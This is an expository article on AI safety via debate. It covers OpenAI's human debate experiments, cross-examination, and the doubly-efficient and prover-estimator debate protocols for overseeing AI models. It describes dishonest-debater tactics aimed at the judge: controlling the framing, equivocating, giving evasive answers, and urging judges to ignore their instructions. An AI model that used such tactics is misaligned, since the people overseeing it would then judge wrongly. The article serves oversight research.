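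They do allow for a second sort of argument, which is robust in that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If the conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the final steps are false, then 44 random checks will find a false step with a probability of about 99%, and the challenger doesn't need to know where to look. The later protocols that let the prover or a fixed rule pick the subclaim rely on this robustness.

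## Binding a debater to an answer: the human debates at OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

A team at OpenAI ran debates between people and ran into several failures, the last of which was obfuscated arguments. The earlier failures were mostly conversational. Losing debaters could change the subject or the meaning of their words, and the team rewrote the rules as it found new ways debaters did this.

### Experts, laymen and physics puzzles

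Human experts stood in for AI models in these debates. *Writeup* compares such a model to a physicist whose pay depends on how good his answers look to a layman. Rules that get true answers from the physicist might also work on the model.

Two debaters who understood a problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought and little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

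At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed. But debates still failed too often even when the judges were smart, motivated people who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

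The team then aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In theory, honest debaters have a systematic advantage, so a small improvement over a baseline would not have been convincing. A high target is also quick to test, since a few wrong verdicts show that a format misses it.

The team made the target easier to reach in one respect by avoiding questions whose answers were known but hard to explain. A puzzle about slinkies had caused trouble because videos show what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. Avoiding such questions meant that the debates did not test what an expert knows only from observation. Other puzzles turned out to have a second defensible answer. Barnes and Christiano describe a later remedy, a "question-definer"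 who knew no more physics than the judge and ruled on what the puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate. Neither debater could then decide what the opening question meant.

### Control of the framing

Debaters in the free-text format often dodged questions, as one did when asked about ice of varying density, and many debates came to look like two people repeating the most persuasive part of their case. A more attentive judge might not have helped much. Barnes told Filan that someone listening to two physicists who each claim the other has made a mistake has no way to know which mistake to look into.

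Dishonest debaters could also do well by answering everything and controlling the frame. Suppose the question is whether the water in a glass rises when an ordinary ice cube floating in it melts. The correct answer is that it stays level. A dishonest debater might argue as follows:

- Part of the ice sticks out above the surface.
- When the ice melts, that part ends up in the glass as water.
- Adding water to a glass raises the level.

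All three statements are true, so an honest debater can't point to a false one. The argument omits that ice shrinks as it melts, by exactly the volume that was above the water. If she spends her turn explaining this, she is still talking about the part above the surface, whereas her own argument would have started from the weight of the ice. The team noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the honest side could only attack the dishonest side's framework than when the dishonest side could only attack the honest side's.

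### Structured rounds

The new rules gave both debaters the same jobs at the same time, so that neither could set the frame by speaking first. A round went like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes an argument of two to four supporting claims, without seeing the other's. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, has to fit into 250 characters.
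2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again simultaneously and in at most 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the structure of the argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to his own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it disputes, becomes the subject of the next round.

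In the melting-ice debate, the honest debater could now present her argument from weight alongside the dishonest debater's argument, and she could object that its three claims don't support its conclusion.

The rules left open who should pick the claim-objection pair in the fourth step. For the time being, the team let the dishonest debater pick, "in order to be conservative". If the honest debater wins even then, she should do at least as well when someone else picks. Her handicap was limited because he could choose only among objections that one of them had challenged. If she objected only to real flaws, her objections gave him few chances to steer the debate away from those flaws. But he could also object to her argument, and if she challenged his objection, he could make it the subject of the next round.

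By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had replaced this stopgap. One option was to let each debater propose a pair and draw lots. They then added the charge for picking that stops a dishonest debater from repeating one question forever. If only one debater is willing to pay, that debater picks, and if both are, a draw decides between them. Say a pick costs 2 points and a win is worth 100. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can pay for five picks, reach it, and come out 90 points ahead. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can pay for the same five picks and find nothing. Barnes's reason for not letting the judge pick was that he would be guessing each time, whereas the debaters know which line of attack will expose a lie. (Obfuscated arguments are a problem precisely because they remove this knowledge.)

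The structured rounds also changed the judge's task from weighing two whole cases against each other to deciding whether the last claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, assuming that exactly one debater was honest. The team was unsure how the judge should treat concessions. He was supposed to treat conceded objections as probably valid, but the honest debater may concede a bad objection simply because it does her little harm. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. He gains from raising any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time, and the honest debater gains from challenging it only if that raises her chance of winning above what it would be if she conceded.

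"True" was a difficult standard to apply as well. For example, it is hard to say whether "the king of France is bald" is true when France has no king. Barnes and Christiano instead had the judge choose the better of two answers to a question, so a debater could express doubt and still win. But if the honest debater puts a claim at 98% and the dishonest one puts it at 99.99%, the dishonest answer looks better in the 98 debates out of 100 where the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a logarithmic rule. Under natural logarithms, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses points on average.

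What counts as "better" also depends on the judge's values. Barnes told Filan that teams in American policy debate sometimes argue that the judges are morally obliged to vote for them, and an AI debater could similarly try to persuade a judge to ignore his instructions. The OpenAI work largely assumed that judges would follow their instructions.

### Words with two meanings

Once a debater had to defend one particular claim, its meaning mattered a good deal. *Writeup* illustrates this with a debate about how many primes are at most 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine. He hides the extra prime by saying that five primes are at most 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend this, he can say that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 is counted again.

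If the honest debater attacks the first number, her opponent lists 2, 3 and 5. If she attacks the second, he lists 5 and 7. Both lists are correct, and both include 5.

In general, the dishonest debater argues that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies $Y$, where $X$ has a weak reading that is true and a strong reading that would imply $Y$. The coder whose function "checks its input" uses the same trick. Who wins depends on which reading the dishonest debater adopts and which of the two claims the honest debater attacks.

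| Reading of $X$ | She attacks "$X$ is true" | She attacks "$X$ implies $Y$" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | He wins | She wins |
| Strong | She wins | He wins |

Whoever chooses second wins, even under perfect play. In ordinary debate, he chooses a reading after seeing her attack, so he wins both times. If he had to choose first, she would win both times. In the distributive law's two games, by contrast, perfect play gave the same result in either order.

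With primes, a debater could ask what "between" means before attacking. The physics debates were harder. One dishonest debater argued that an iceberg floats lower once its air bubble has escaped, so its displacement goes up and the tub must overflow. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the total displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also refer to a volume or a weight, and to displaced water or displaced air. A debater can't clear all this up for a layman in 250 characters. Telling the judge that the opponent had used the words differently a round earlier worked only sometimes. The judge also couldn't rule against whoever was ambiguous, because the honest debater would inevitably write ambiguous sentences too.

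### Questions to an earlier copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down, before the debate, every claim they might need. She gave this up because nobody can list in advance the answers to everything an opponent may ask. The idea of questioning an earlier copy of the debater instead came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Questioning the copy commits the debater to an answer only when somebody needs one.

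Under the resulting rules for cross-examination, a debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of whoever wrote the earlier statement, as he was just after writing it, replies in up to 200 characters. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge spends time on it only if a debater quotes it.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so she attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, she would have attacked the split, because the two ranges would overlap. In the iceberg debate, she asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If it covers only the ice, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling.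 If it covers both, she attacks the claim that the whole thing sinks lower, because the air escapes. If the copy rejects both readings, she rephrases the question, and if it keeps evading, she shows the judge the evasions.

The dishonest debater might have his copies answer at random. To prevent this, the rules let an opponent ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answers she likes. If the copies choose between two answers by coin flip, ten answers have a 99.8% chance of including both. The rule also puts an honest debater at some risk. If her copies misread a question one time in twenty, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one mistaken answer that her opponent can quote.

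*Writeup* says cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. It does not report verdict rates with and without cross-examination, so how much it helped is unknown.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate decide problems beyond PSPACE. Ordinary debate is limited to PSPACE because a computer can find the best play by trying one line of moves after another, using little more memory than it needs to store a single transcript.

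*Writeup* explains what changes when a computation runs for $2^n$ steps and its memory, at any moment, holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate. The dishonest debater misstates the final result and briefly describes the state of the memory at the start, halfway and at the end. If the descriptions were exact, the honest debater could pick whichever half contains an error, as Bob did when counting primes, but a short description fits many exact states.

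In the first round, she needs only one question. The midpoint that really follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the midpoint that would lead to the false ending, so she asks for that bit and attacks the half that is inconsistent with the answer. After another round or so, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many exact states may fit each description, and she can't find out which half is wrong with any manageable number of questions.

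Cross-examination lets the honest debater put every such question to a copy of her opponent from the start of the debate. That copy doesn't know which stretch is in dispute, so its answers can't depend on it. Suppose that, for every bit at every step, the copy gives one answer more than half the time. Those answers commit the opponent to a complete record of the computation, although nobody has written it down. The honest debater knows what the copy would say and follows the record to a single false step, which involves only a few bits. If her opponent defends those bits, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If he gives different ones, she asks the early copy about them several times and quotes the contradiction.

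Such a record can also contain choices, for example an exponentially long solution to a puzzle. *NEXP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution of exponential length in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

The proof is in a separate document, which one reader found hard to parse. He asked for a statement in standard terms. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that for debaters with limited computing power, both this result and the PSPACE result weaken to MA.

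The argument also depends on the honest debater knowing how her opponent's copies will answer. The team expected this because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that each copy could spend its effort on its own side and know little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the model's internal calculations, as well as weights, so that one model would in effect argue both sides.

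Training might then be unstable. A dishonest debater wants his answers to match those of his copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent, who is also a copy. *Writeup* compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Partners lose if they choose different moves, and they can't agree on a move in secret. Any reasoning that leads partners to the same move also lets the other team predict it. The OpenAI team thought the game had no equilibrium, which makes it unclear what perfect play would be.

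(The word has a second use. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), cross-examination means that one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for checking. That is closer to the 2018 game, and the class of problems it settles is based on PSPACE.)

### Human stand-ins for a copy

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the statement he asked about. The opponent confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, since a debater about to lose could keep going back forever.

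The second substitute uses teams of two. Debaters A and B have partners, A\* and B\*, who leave the room before the debate. A and B write notes on what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If A suspects that B has adjusted an answer to suit later events, he calls a challenge. B\* reads the debate and notes up to the original statement and answers the same question B did. A\* then reads the whole debate and both answers and guesses which one B\* wrote. If he guesses right, team A wins.

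The OpenAI team had not tried this version when it published the rules, and readers soon found ways to exploit it. Someone who guesses blindly between two answers is right half the time, so a team whose chance of persuading the judge has fallen to 20% should call a challenge at once, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A challenge also lets A\* read everything, so a debater in trouble can use one to update his partner and coordinate their story. If the rules permitted only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

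Another reader called the 50% chance a fatal flaw and suggested yes-or-no questions instead. B\* would answer from B's notes, and A would win outright if the two answers differed. The reader acknowledged that A could still ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest partners might well disagree. The first reader pointed out that B and B\* could agree to say yes to everything. Flipping the wording at random might prevent that. A could also phrase his question so that a yes would help his own case, since the answers become part of the argument.

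None of these replies addresses the problem of irrelevant questions. In the version for AI models, the judge reads the conflicting answers and can dismiss a slip that doesn't matter. Under the yes-or-no rule, any mismatch ends the debate, so a debater can use the right to bind an opponent to win without showing that the opponent is wrong. Barnes and Christiano later describe a milder rule for teams, in which a debater's partner answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a reason to keep clear notes, but a mismatch doesn't win the debate.

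### A search for skilled liars

In August 2020, Barnes asked for volunteers to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). She wanted people who knew physics, were good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. The judges would have five minutes for the final round. She planned to start with a small pilot and, if the rules held up, to recruit more players or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

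The judges had to be careful readers who didn't know the physics. Barnes and Christiano describe screening for people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Their December report gives no win rate for this contest, and neither it nor *Writeup* reports whether any set of rules met the 90% target. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team had done. The debates gave good evidence that particular formats fail, since showing this takes only one dishonest strategy that keeps working. The case for the repairs rests on worked examples and arguments about what a dishonest debater could try next.

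By early 2020, the repairs had already failed against one argument. Barnes was debating both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Cross-examination couldn't help, because the dishonest debater didn't know where the mistake was either.

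## The challenger may stop the debate at any step: doubly-efficient debate

In both the Bernoulli and RSA-2048 debates, the challenger knew the argument contained an error but had no feasible way to find it. The protocols Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 make the search feasible. The prover writes out her whole computation in steps small enough for a person to judge, and the challenger needs to name only one of them.

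### A full transcript and one disputed step

The simplest protocol starts from a program $M$, a set of instructions that both debaters know. The instructions may be in ordinary language, and some may require a human judgment. Alice claims that $M$ outputs "yes" on a given input, and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes out a transcript with the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step uses.
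3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's claim is true, she writes out the program's real run, and any step Bob names passes the check. If her claim is false, her transcript must contain an error, because the real run does not end in "yes". Bob finds an error by running the program himself and comparing the results. The first entry that differs from his must be wrong, since everything it depends on is correct.

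Suppose Alice again claims that 8,051 is prime, and the program $M$ consists of dividing it by every number from 2 to 89. She has to write down all 88 remainders. Bob does the same divisions and finds that the lists first differ at 83, so he no longer needs to know a factor in advance. For RSA-2048, this program would take about $2^{1024}$ divisions, so Alice could never finish the transcript. She would need a program that finishes in reasonable time, such as a fast primality test, and Bob could run that too.

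The program, not Alice, decides how the claim splits into steps. Alice must commit to all her answers before Bob picks a step, and the debate ends when he picks.

### What each party pays

"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computation. The term comes from work on delegated computing, in which a weak computer checks a calculation by a strong one it doesn't trust. If the program takes $T$ steps and each question to the human-judgment oracle is $l$ bits long, the costs are:

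| Party | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | $O(T \log T)$ time |
| Judge | $O(l \log T)$ time |
| Judge's questions to the oracle | $O(1)$ |

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". An honest debater therefore needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the program runs. The logarithms come from keeping track of positions in the transcript. The theorem puts no limit on the dishonest debater's computation, whereas the 2018 theorem required the honest debater to have unlimited computation.

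The theory of delegated computing usually has one prover and no challenger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add the challenger because the main theorems of that theory fail once a program can consult a black box, and human judgment is such a box. (*How to Avoid Debate* later constructs single-prover protocols for computations with an oracle.)

### A million steps or twenty halvings

A second protocol in the same work avoids the long transcript by repeatedly halving the computation, as in the debate about counting primes. In each round, Alice states the complete contents of the program's memory at the midpoint, and Bob picks the half that contains an error. A million-step computation takes about 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

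| | Full transcript | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes | 1,000,000 entries | about 20 memory states |
| Bob chooses | one step | one half, about 20 times |
| The judge reads | Bob's pointer and the entries for one step | every memory state |
| Each honest debater computes | on the order of a million steps | on the order of a million steps |

Halving shortens the debate but doesn't reduce the computation. Bob can tell which half is wrong only by running the program through it. If he can't and guesses every time, he reaches the faulty step in about one debate in a million.

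The judge may also have more to read. If the memory holds a draft contract of 100,000 characters, 20 states come to two million characters. With the full transcript, he can skip nearly everything, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a formal definition of cross-examination that lets the judge read selected parts.

### When people would answer differently

Both protocols assume that a question has one human answer. In practice, people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. Asking it a question is like picking a person at random and recording their answer. Because each answer depends on who is picked, Alice can be right or wrong only about how often people would say yes.

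Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgment. Each step of the debate goes like this:

1. Alice reports the probability that the answer is yes. For one study, she might say that three people in four would find a clear flaw.
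2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each side contributes a number, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. They use separate copies for this, so that neither side can adjust its number to the other's. The result is then uniformly random as long as one side is honest.
3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes, and otherwise it is no. Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out.
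4. Bob may abort the debate. If he doesn't, they go on to the next step.

If Bob never aborts, the last entry is the verdict. If he aborts, the judge asks many people the question at that step and compares the share who say yes with Alice's number. Bob wins if the two differ by too much, and otherwise Alice wins.

Bob can stop the debate at any step, but this rarely helps him against an honest prover, because the judge's sample will confirm her number at least 98% of the time. A dishonest Bob would do better to let the debate run to the end, because the program may output "no" up to a third of the time when the right answer is yes.

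In another version, Alice also designs the review. She proposes a plan and justifies it, and the program first checks that each part of the justification is clearly correct. This gives Alice some control over the split, but she has to defend it step by step, and the challenger can still stop the debate at any step.

### How far small errors may spread

Bob can't detect very small misreports. If Alice shades every probability slightly in her favour, a long program could turn many tiny errors into a wrong verdict. The theorem therefore applies only to programs that satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how much the result can change when the judgments change. If $\mathcal{O}$ gives the real human judgments and $\mathcal{O}'$ gives any others, then for every input $x$

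$$\left|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The right-hand side is $K$ times the largest change in the probability of a yes to any question $z$. If $K = 1$ and the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a "yes" verdict also changes by at most one point.

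Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with a parity. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The share of yes answers hardly changes, but a program that reports whether the number of yeses is odd is right only about 57% of the time, little better than a coin flip. For this parity program, $K$ is at least 432.

An "all must be true" rule can be just as fragile. If a contract has 1,000 sound clauses and a reader approves each with probability 99.9%, the whole contract passes only 37% of the time. A program can reduce this risk by asking several people about each clause and taking the majority answer, provided opinion on the clauses isn't evenly split. So the condition naturally suits a literature review that averages many studies, but a contract in which one comma matters needs a carefully designed program.

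### Twenty million answers to settle one dispute

The proof sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, which is $150K$ rounded up, and has the judge collect $r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$ answers after an abort. Even in the easy case of $K = 1$, this gives $d = 150$ and

$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

Doubling $K$ quadruples the number of answers the judge needs. He needs so many because he rules against Alice if her figure is off by $1/(4d)$, or one part in 600. If she says that 75% of people would find a flaw and the true figure is 74%, she should lose.

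Bob is supposed to abort only when his estimate differs from hers by at least one part in 300, twice the judge's threshold. The margin protects an honest Bob from losing a justified challenge because of an unlucky sample. Smaller misreports may pass, but the Lipschitz condition keeps their combined effect on the verdict below one part in 150.

With these allowances, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict from about 130 repetitions of the debate would give the right answer 99% of the time, though a dishonest debater could force a dispute in many of them.

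The 19.9 million human answers needed for one dispute don't increase with the length of the program, as the theorem guarantees. But a million-step program contains at most a million questions for people, so running it with real human answers would take at most about a twentieth as many answers as one dispute. At $K = 1$ the protocol saves human effort only when the program contains more than about 20 million such questions. The proof also requires a lot of computation from an honest debater, which simulates about 80 million judgments at every step of a million-step program to estimate its probabilities. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would avoid this.

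The constants are surely looser than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs, with somewhat different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants. Even with better constants, the judge's work won't be small as long as the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. An opinion poll with that margin of error at 95% confidence would need roughly 350,000 respondents.

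### The price of an error that can be found

An honest Bob can find the error because he can repeat everything Alice did. This prevents obfuscated arguments, but only for problems whose full solution is short enough to write down in steps that people can judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited computing power, but on a narrower class of problems.

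*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers how serious this limit is. It argues that anything an AI does can in principle be broken into human-sized steps, because human judgment and the AI's work are both computations, and on a widely held view of computing, either can imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be too large to be practical. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, which Alice can apply in a moment, but she can't write out a justification that a person could follow because it might be as long as the data.

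Bob also has to predict human judgments accurately to know when to abort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of the models. They leave open whether the theorem still holds if the debaters can predict only roughly what people would say, or if people are wrong about some questions. Randomness in the oracle can represent disagreement among people, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. For example, if 90% of readers would miss a flaw in a caffeine study, an honest debater under these rules reports that 10% would see it.

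The right to abort matters even more once the model is in use. The debate still runs, but no human takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob aborts or points out a flaw. Nobody collects answers to check whether an abort was justified, so the penalty for a needless abort applies only during training.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* studies the judge's work more closely. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debaters' messages together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The measure does not count the length of the messages or the debaters' computation, and the results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

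Suppose the question is what a circuit outputs. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for instance with "and" or "or". Alice says that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if she has written 1 there. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the judge reads

$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

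bits. The logarithm is the length of Bob's pointer, and the other three bits are the values of the gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

The debaters can also divide the choices differently for the same question, starting at the circuit's output and working down one gate at a time. Alice chooses which input to follow at every "and" gate and Bob chooses at every "or" gate, much as in van Benthem's logic games. At the end, the judge compares one bit of the question with what they claimed. Both debaters direct him, but he has to read every choice. If the million gates are arranged in 1,000 layers, he may need to read about 1,000 bits instead of 23.

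The pointing method also works on the judge's own reasoning. In any debate that an efficient judge could decide by reading all of it, Alice can write out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then checks only that gate. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this to prove that a judge can decide every problem in *PSPACE/poly* by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. This class is PSPACE plus a hint that depends only on $n$ and whose length is polynomial in $n$. No problem outside the class can be decided by a debate in which the judge reads so few bits.

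The judge also has to read some minimum number of bits. If he reads $k$ bits, deciding after each one where to look next, there are fewer than $2^k$ places he could ever look. So if the answer can depend on any bit of a million-bit question, he needs to read about 20. The paper's conclusion gives roughly 20 as enough for a question of this size, however complex the problem, but the theorem doesn't prove that much. If the judge's computation takes $n^3$ gates, for example, the theorem proves that 63 bits are enough, which is still very few. Proving that some efficiently solvable problem needs even $\log_2(n) + 6$ bits would be a breakthrough in the study of circuits, because it would show that the problem requires at least $8n$ gates, and the best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about $5n$.

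In the million-gate debate, 20 of the 23 bits identify the gate for the judge to check, and Bob supplies all 20. If only one gate is wrong and Bob names a different one, the judge checks three bits correctly and accepts a false claim. Reading a few more bits would barely help, because without Bob the judge would have to check half a million gates to have an even chance of finding the faulty one.

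## The prover picks the subclaim: prover-estimator debate

In the protocols described so far, a challenger who thinks an argument is wrong has to say where. Prover-estimator debate drops this requirement. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it is full of bugs without knowing which lines are wrong, and the coder may not know either. Under the new rules, the reviewer only says how likely each part is to be correct, and the coder picks the part to examine.

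The challenger's new name is the *estimator*, since estimating is all he does.

### The rounds

Before the debate, the rules fix the aggregation rule $M_D$, the number of levels $d$, and a number $\rho$ that sets how fast the rewards grow. Then:

1. Alice answers the opening question with yes or no.
2. Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
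3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities also determine how likely he thinks each subclaim is on its own.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces one combination. The aggregation rule turns it into an answer to the current claim, and the rules score Alice's allegation from step 3 against it.
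6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 3.

At the last level, human judgment replaces Bob's draw. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the facts to be judged, so she can't tailor them to the path the debate took.

The levels count down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$. At every level above the last, Alice receives

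$$r_k = \frac{1}{\rho^{k}} \cdot a_k \cdot \big(M_D(x, y^k, z^k) - \hat{p}_k\big).$$

- $\hat{p}_k$ is the probability Bob gave earlier for the current claim.
- $M_D(x, y^k, z^k)$ is the answer, 0 or 1, that follows from the drawn combination $z^k$. Its average over many draws is the probability that Bob's new estimates imply for the same claim.
- $a_k$ is Alice's allegation: $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and $0$ for "about right".
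- $1/\rho^k$ is the weight of the round. Because $k$ counts down, each round weighs $\rho$ times as much as the one before, and the last has weight 1.

Suppose Bob gave a claim 30% and his estimates for its subclaims now imply 70%. On average, Alice gains 0.4 times the weight if she said "too low" and loses the same amount if she said "too high". Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. In the last round, the human answer replaces $M_D$. The opening reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, the smallest of all.

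In Brown-Cohen and Irving's informal account, the judge decides whether Bob's old and new estimates agree. In the formal protocol, the random draw and the aggregation rule determine this instead, so the protocol needs human judgment only at the end.

Alice now both splits the claim and picks the subclaim, but she no longer answers the subclaims. This helps a dishonest prover less than it might seem to, because she gains from picking a subclaim only if she can say how Bob has misjudged it. Alice therefore has to locate an error in Bob's probabilities, a job that fell to Bob in the 2018 game, when he challenged her answers. If she has built an argument whose flaw she can't find herself, she doesn't know which of his probabilities to attack.

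### One split into four

In the earlier example, the false claim is that 8,051 is prime. Alice splits it into four subclaims, each that 8,051 has no factor in a certain range. All four must be true for the claim to hold. The factor is 83, but neither debater has found it. With $d = 1$ and $\rho = 4$, the judge checks the range Alice picks by dividing 8,051 by each of the 22 numbers in it.

Bob knows from a primality test that 8,051 is composite, so he gives Alice's opening claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 75% probability of being true. His new estimates still imply that the opening claim is certainly false, so Alice has earned nothing by the time she picks a range.

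| Range Alice picks | Is it free of factors? | She says "too low" | She says "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–23 | Yes | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 24–45 | Yes | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 46–67 | Yes | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 68–89 | No | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Since Alice doesn't know where the factor is, her expected reward is zero whatever she says. In the 2018 game, a Bob with the same knowledge would have to pick a range himself. He would miss the factor three times out of four, and the false claim would survive.

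The judge may still confirm that 2–23 contains no factor, in which case Alice gains from that debate, even though her lie loses on average.

Suppose instead that the number is 8,053, which is prime, and Bob makes the same complaint. Alice can run the primality test too, so she knows that none of the four ranges contains a factor. She picks any of them, says "too low" and gains 0.25 for certain. Bob could give each range a smaller chance of containing the only factor, but this doesn't help him.

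| Bob's chance of a factor in each range | Alice's reward for the split | Her reward in the last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If Bob had said from the start that 8,053 was prime, he would have lost only the opening reward of $1/16$. He now loses nothing on average by making the complaint that the judge in the 2018 game could neither accept nor dismiss, provided it is justified. If it is not, he loses four times as much as he would have by being honest.

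The example depends on the debaters knowing the same things. If Alice had found the factor 83 and Bob hadn't, she could call 8,051 prime and then earn 0.75 by pointing to her own false subclaim and saying "too high". That is twelve times what an honest prover earns from accurate estimates. When a reader asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same or similar models, with the same heuristics available to both. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who could attend to her thoughts or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expected that she could navigate some arguments that Bob could not defend against.

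### How much a small error may matter

The rewards had to grow fourfold because one false subclaim out of four was enough to sink the claim. The protocol measures this fragility by *ρ-stability*. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims. Consider any way of assigning probabilities to combinations of answers in which each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every such assignment,

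$$\mathbb{P}\big[M_D(x, y, z') \neq M_D(x, y, z)\big] \leq \rho\,\epsilon,$$

where $z'$ is a combination drawn from the assignment. In words, the larger claim comes out wrong at most $\rho$ times as often as the least reliable subclaim. (Li and colleagues build their own protocol on an equivalent measure called fractional block sensitivity.)

For four subclaims that are all true, the value depends on how many must fail before the larger claim does:

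| The larger claim is true if | Failures needed to overturn it | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All four subclaims are true | 1 | 4 |
| At least three are true | 2 | 2 |
| At least two are true | 3 | 4/3 |
| At least one is true | 4 | 1 |

In the top row, a dishonest Bob can give each of the four subclaims a 5% chance of failing and arrange that no two fail together, so the larger claim fails 20% of the time. In the bottom row, he can make the larger claim fail at most 5% of the time, by making all four subclaims fail at once.

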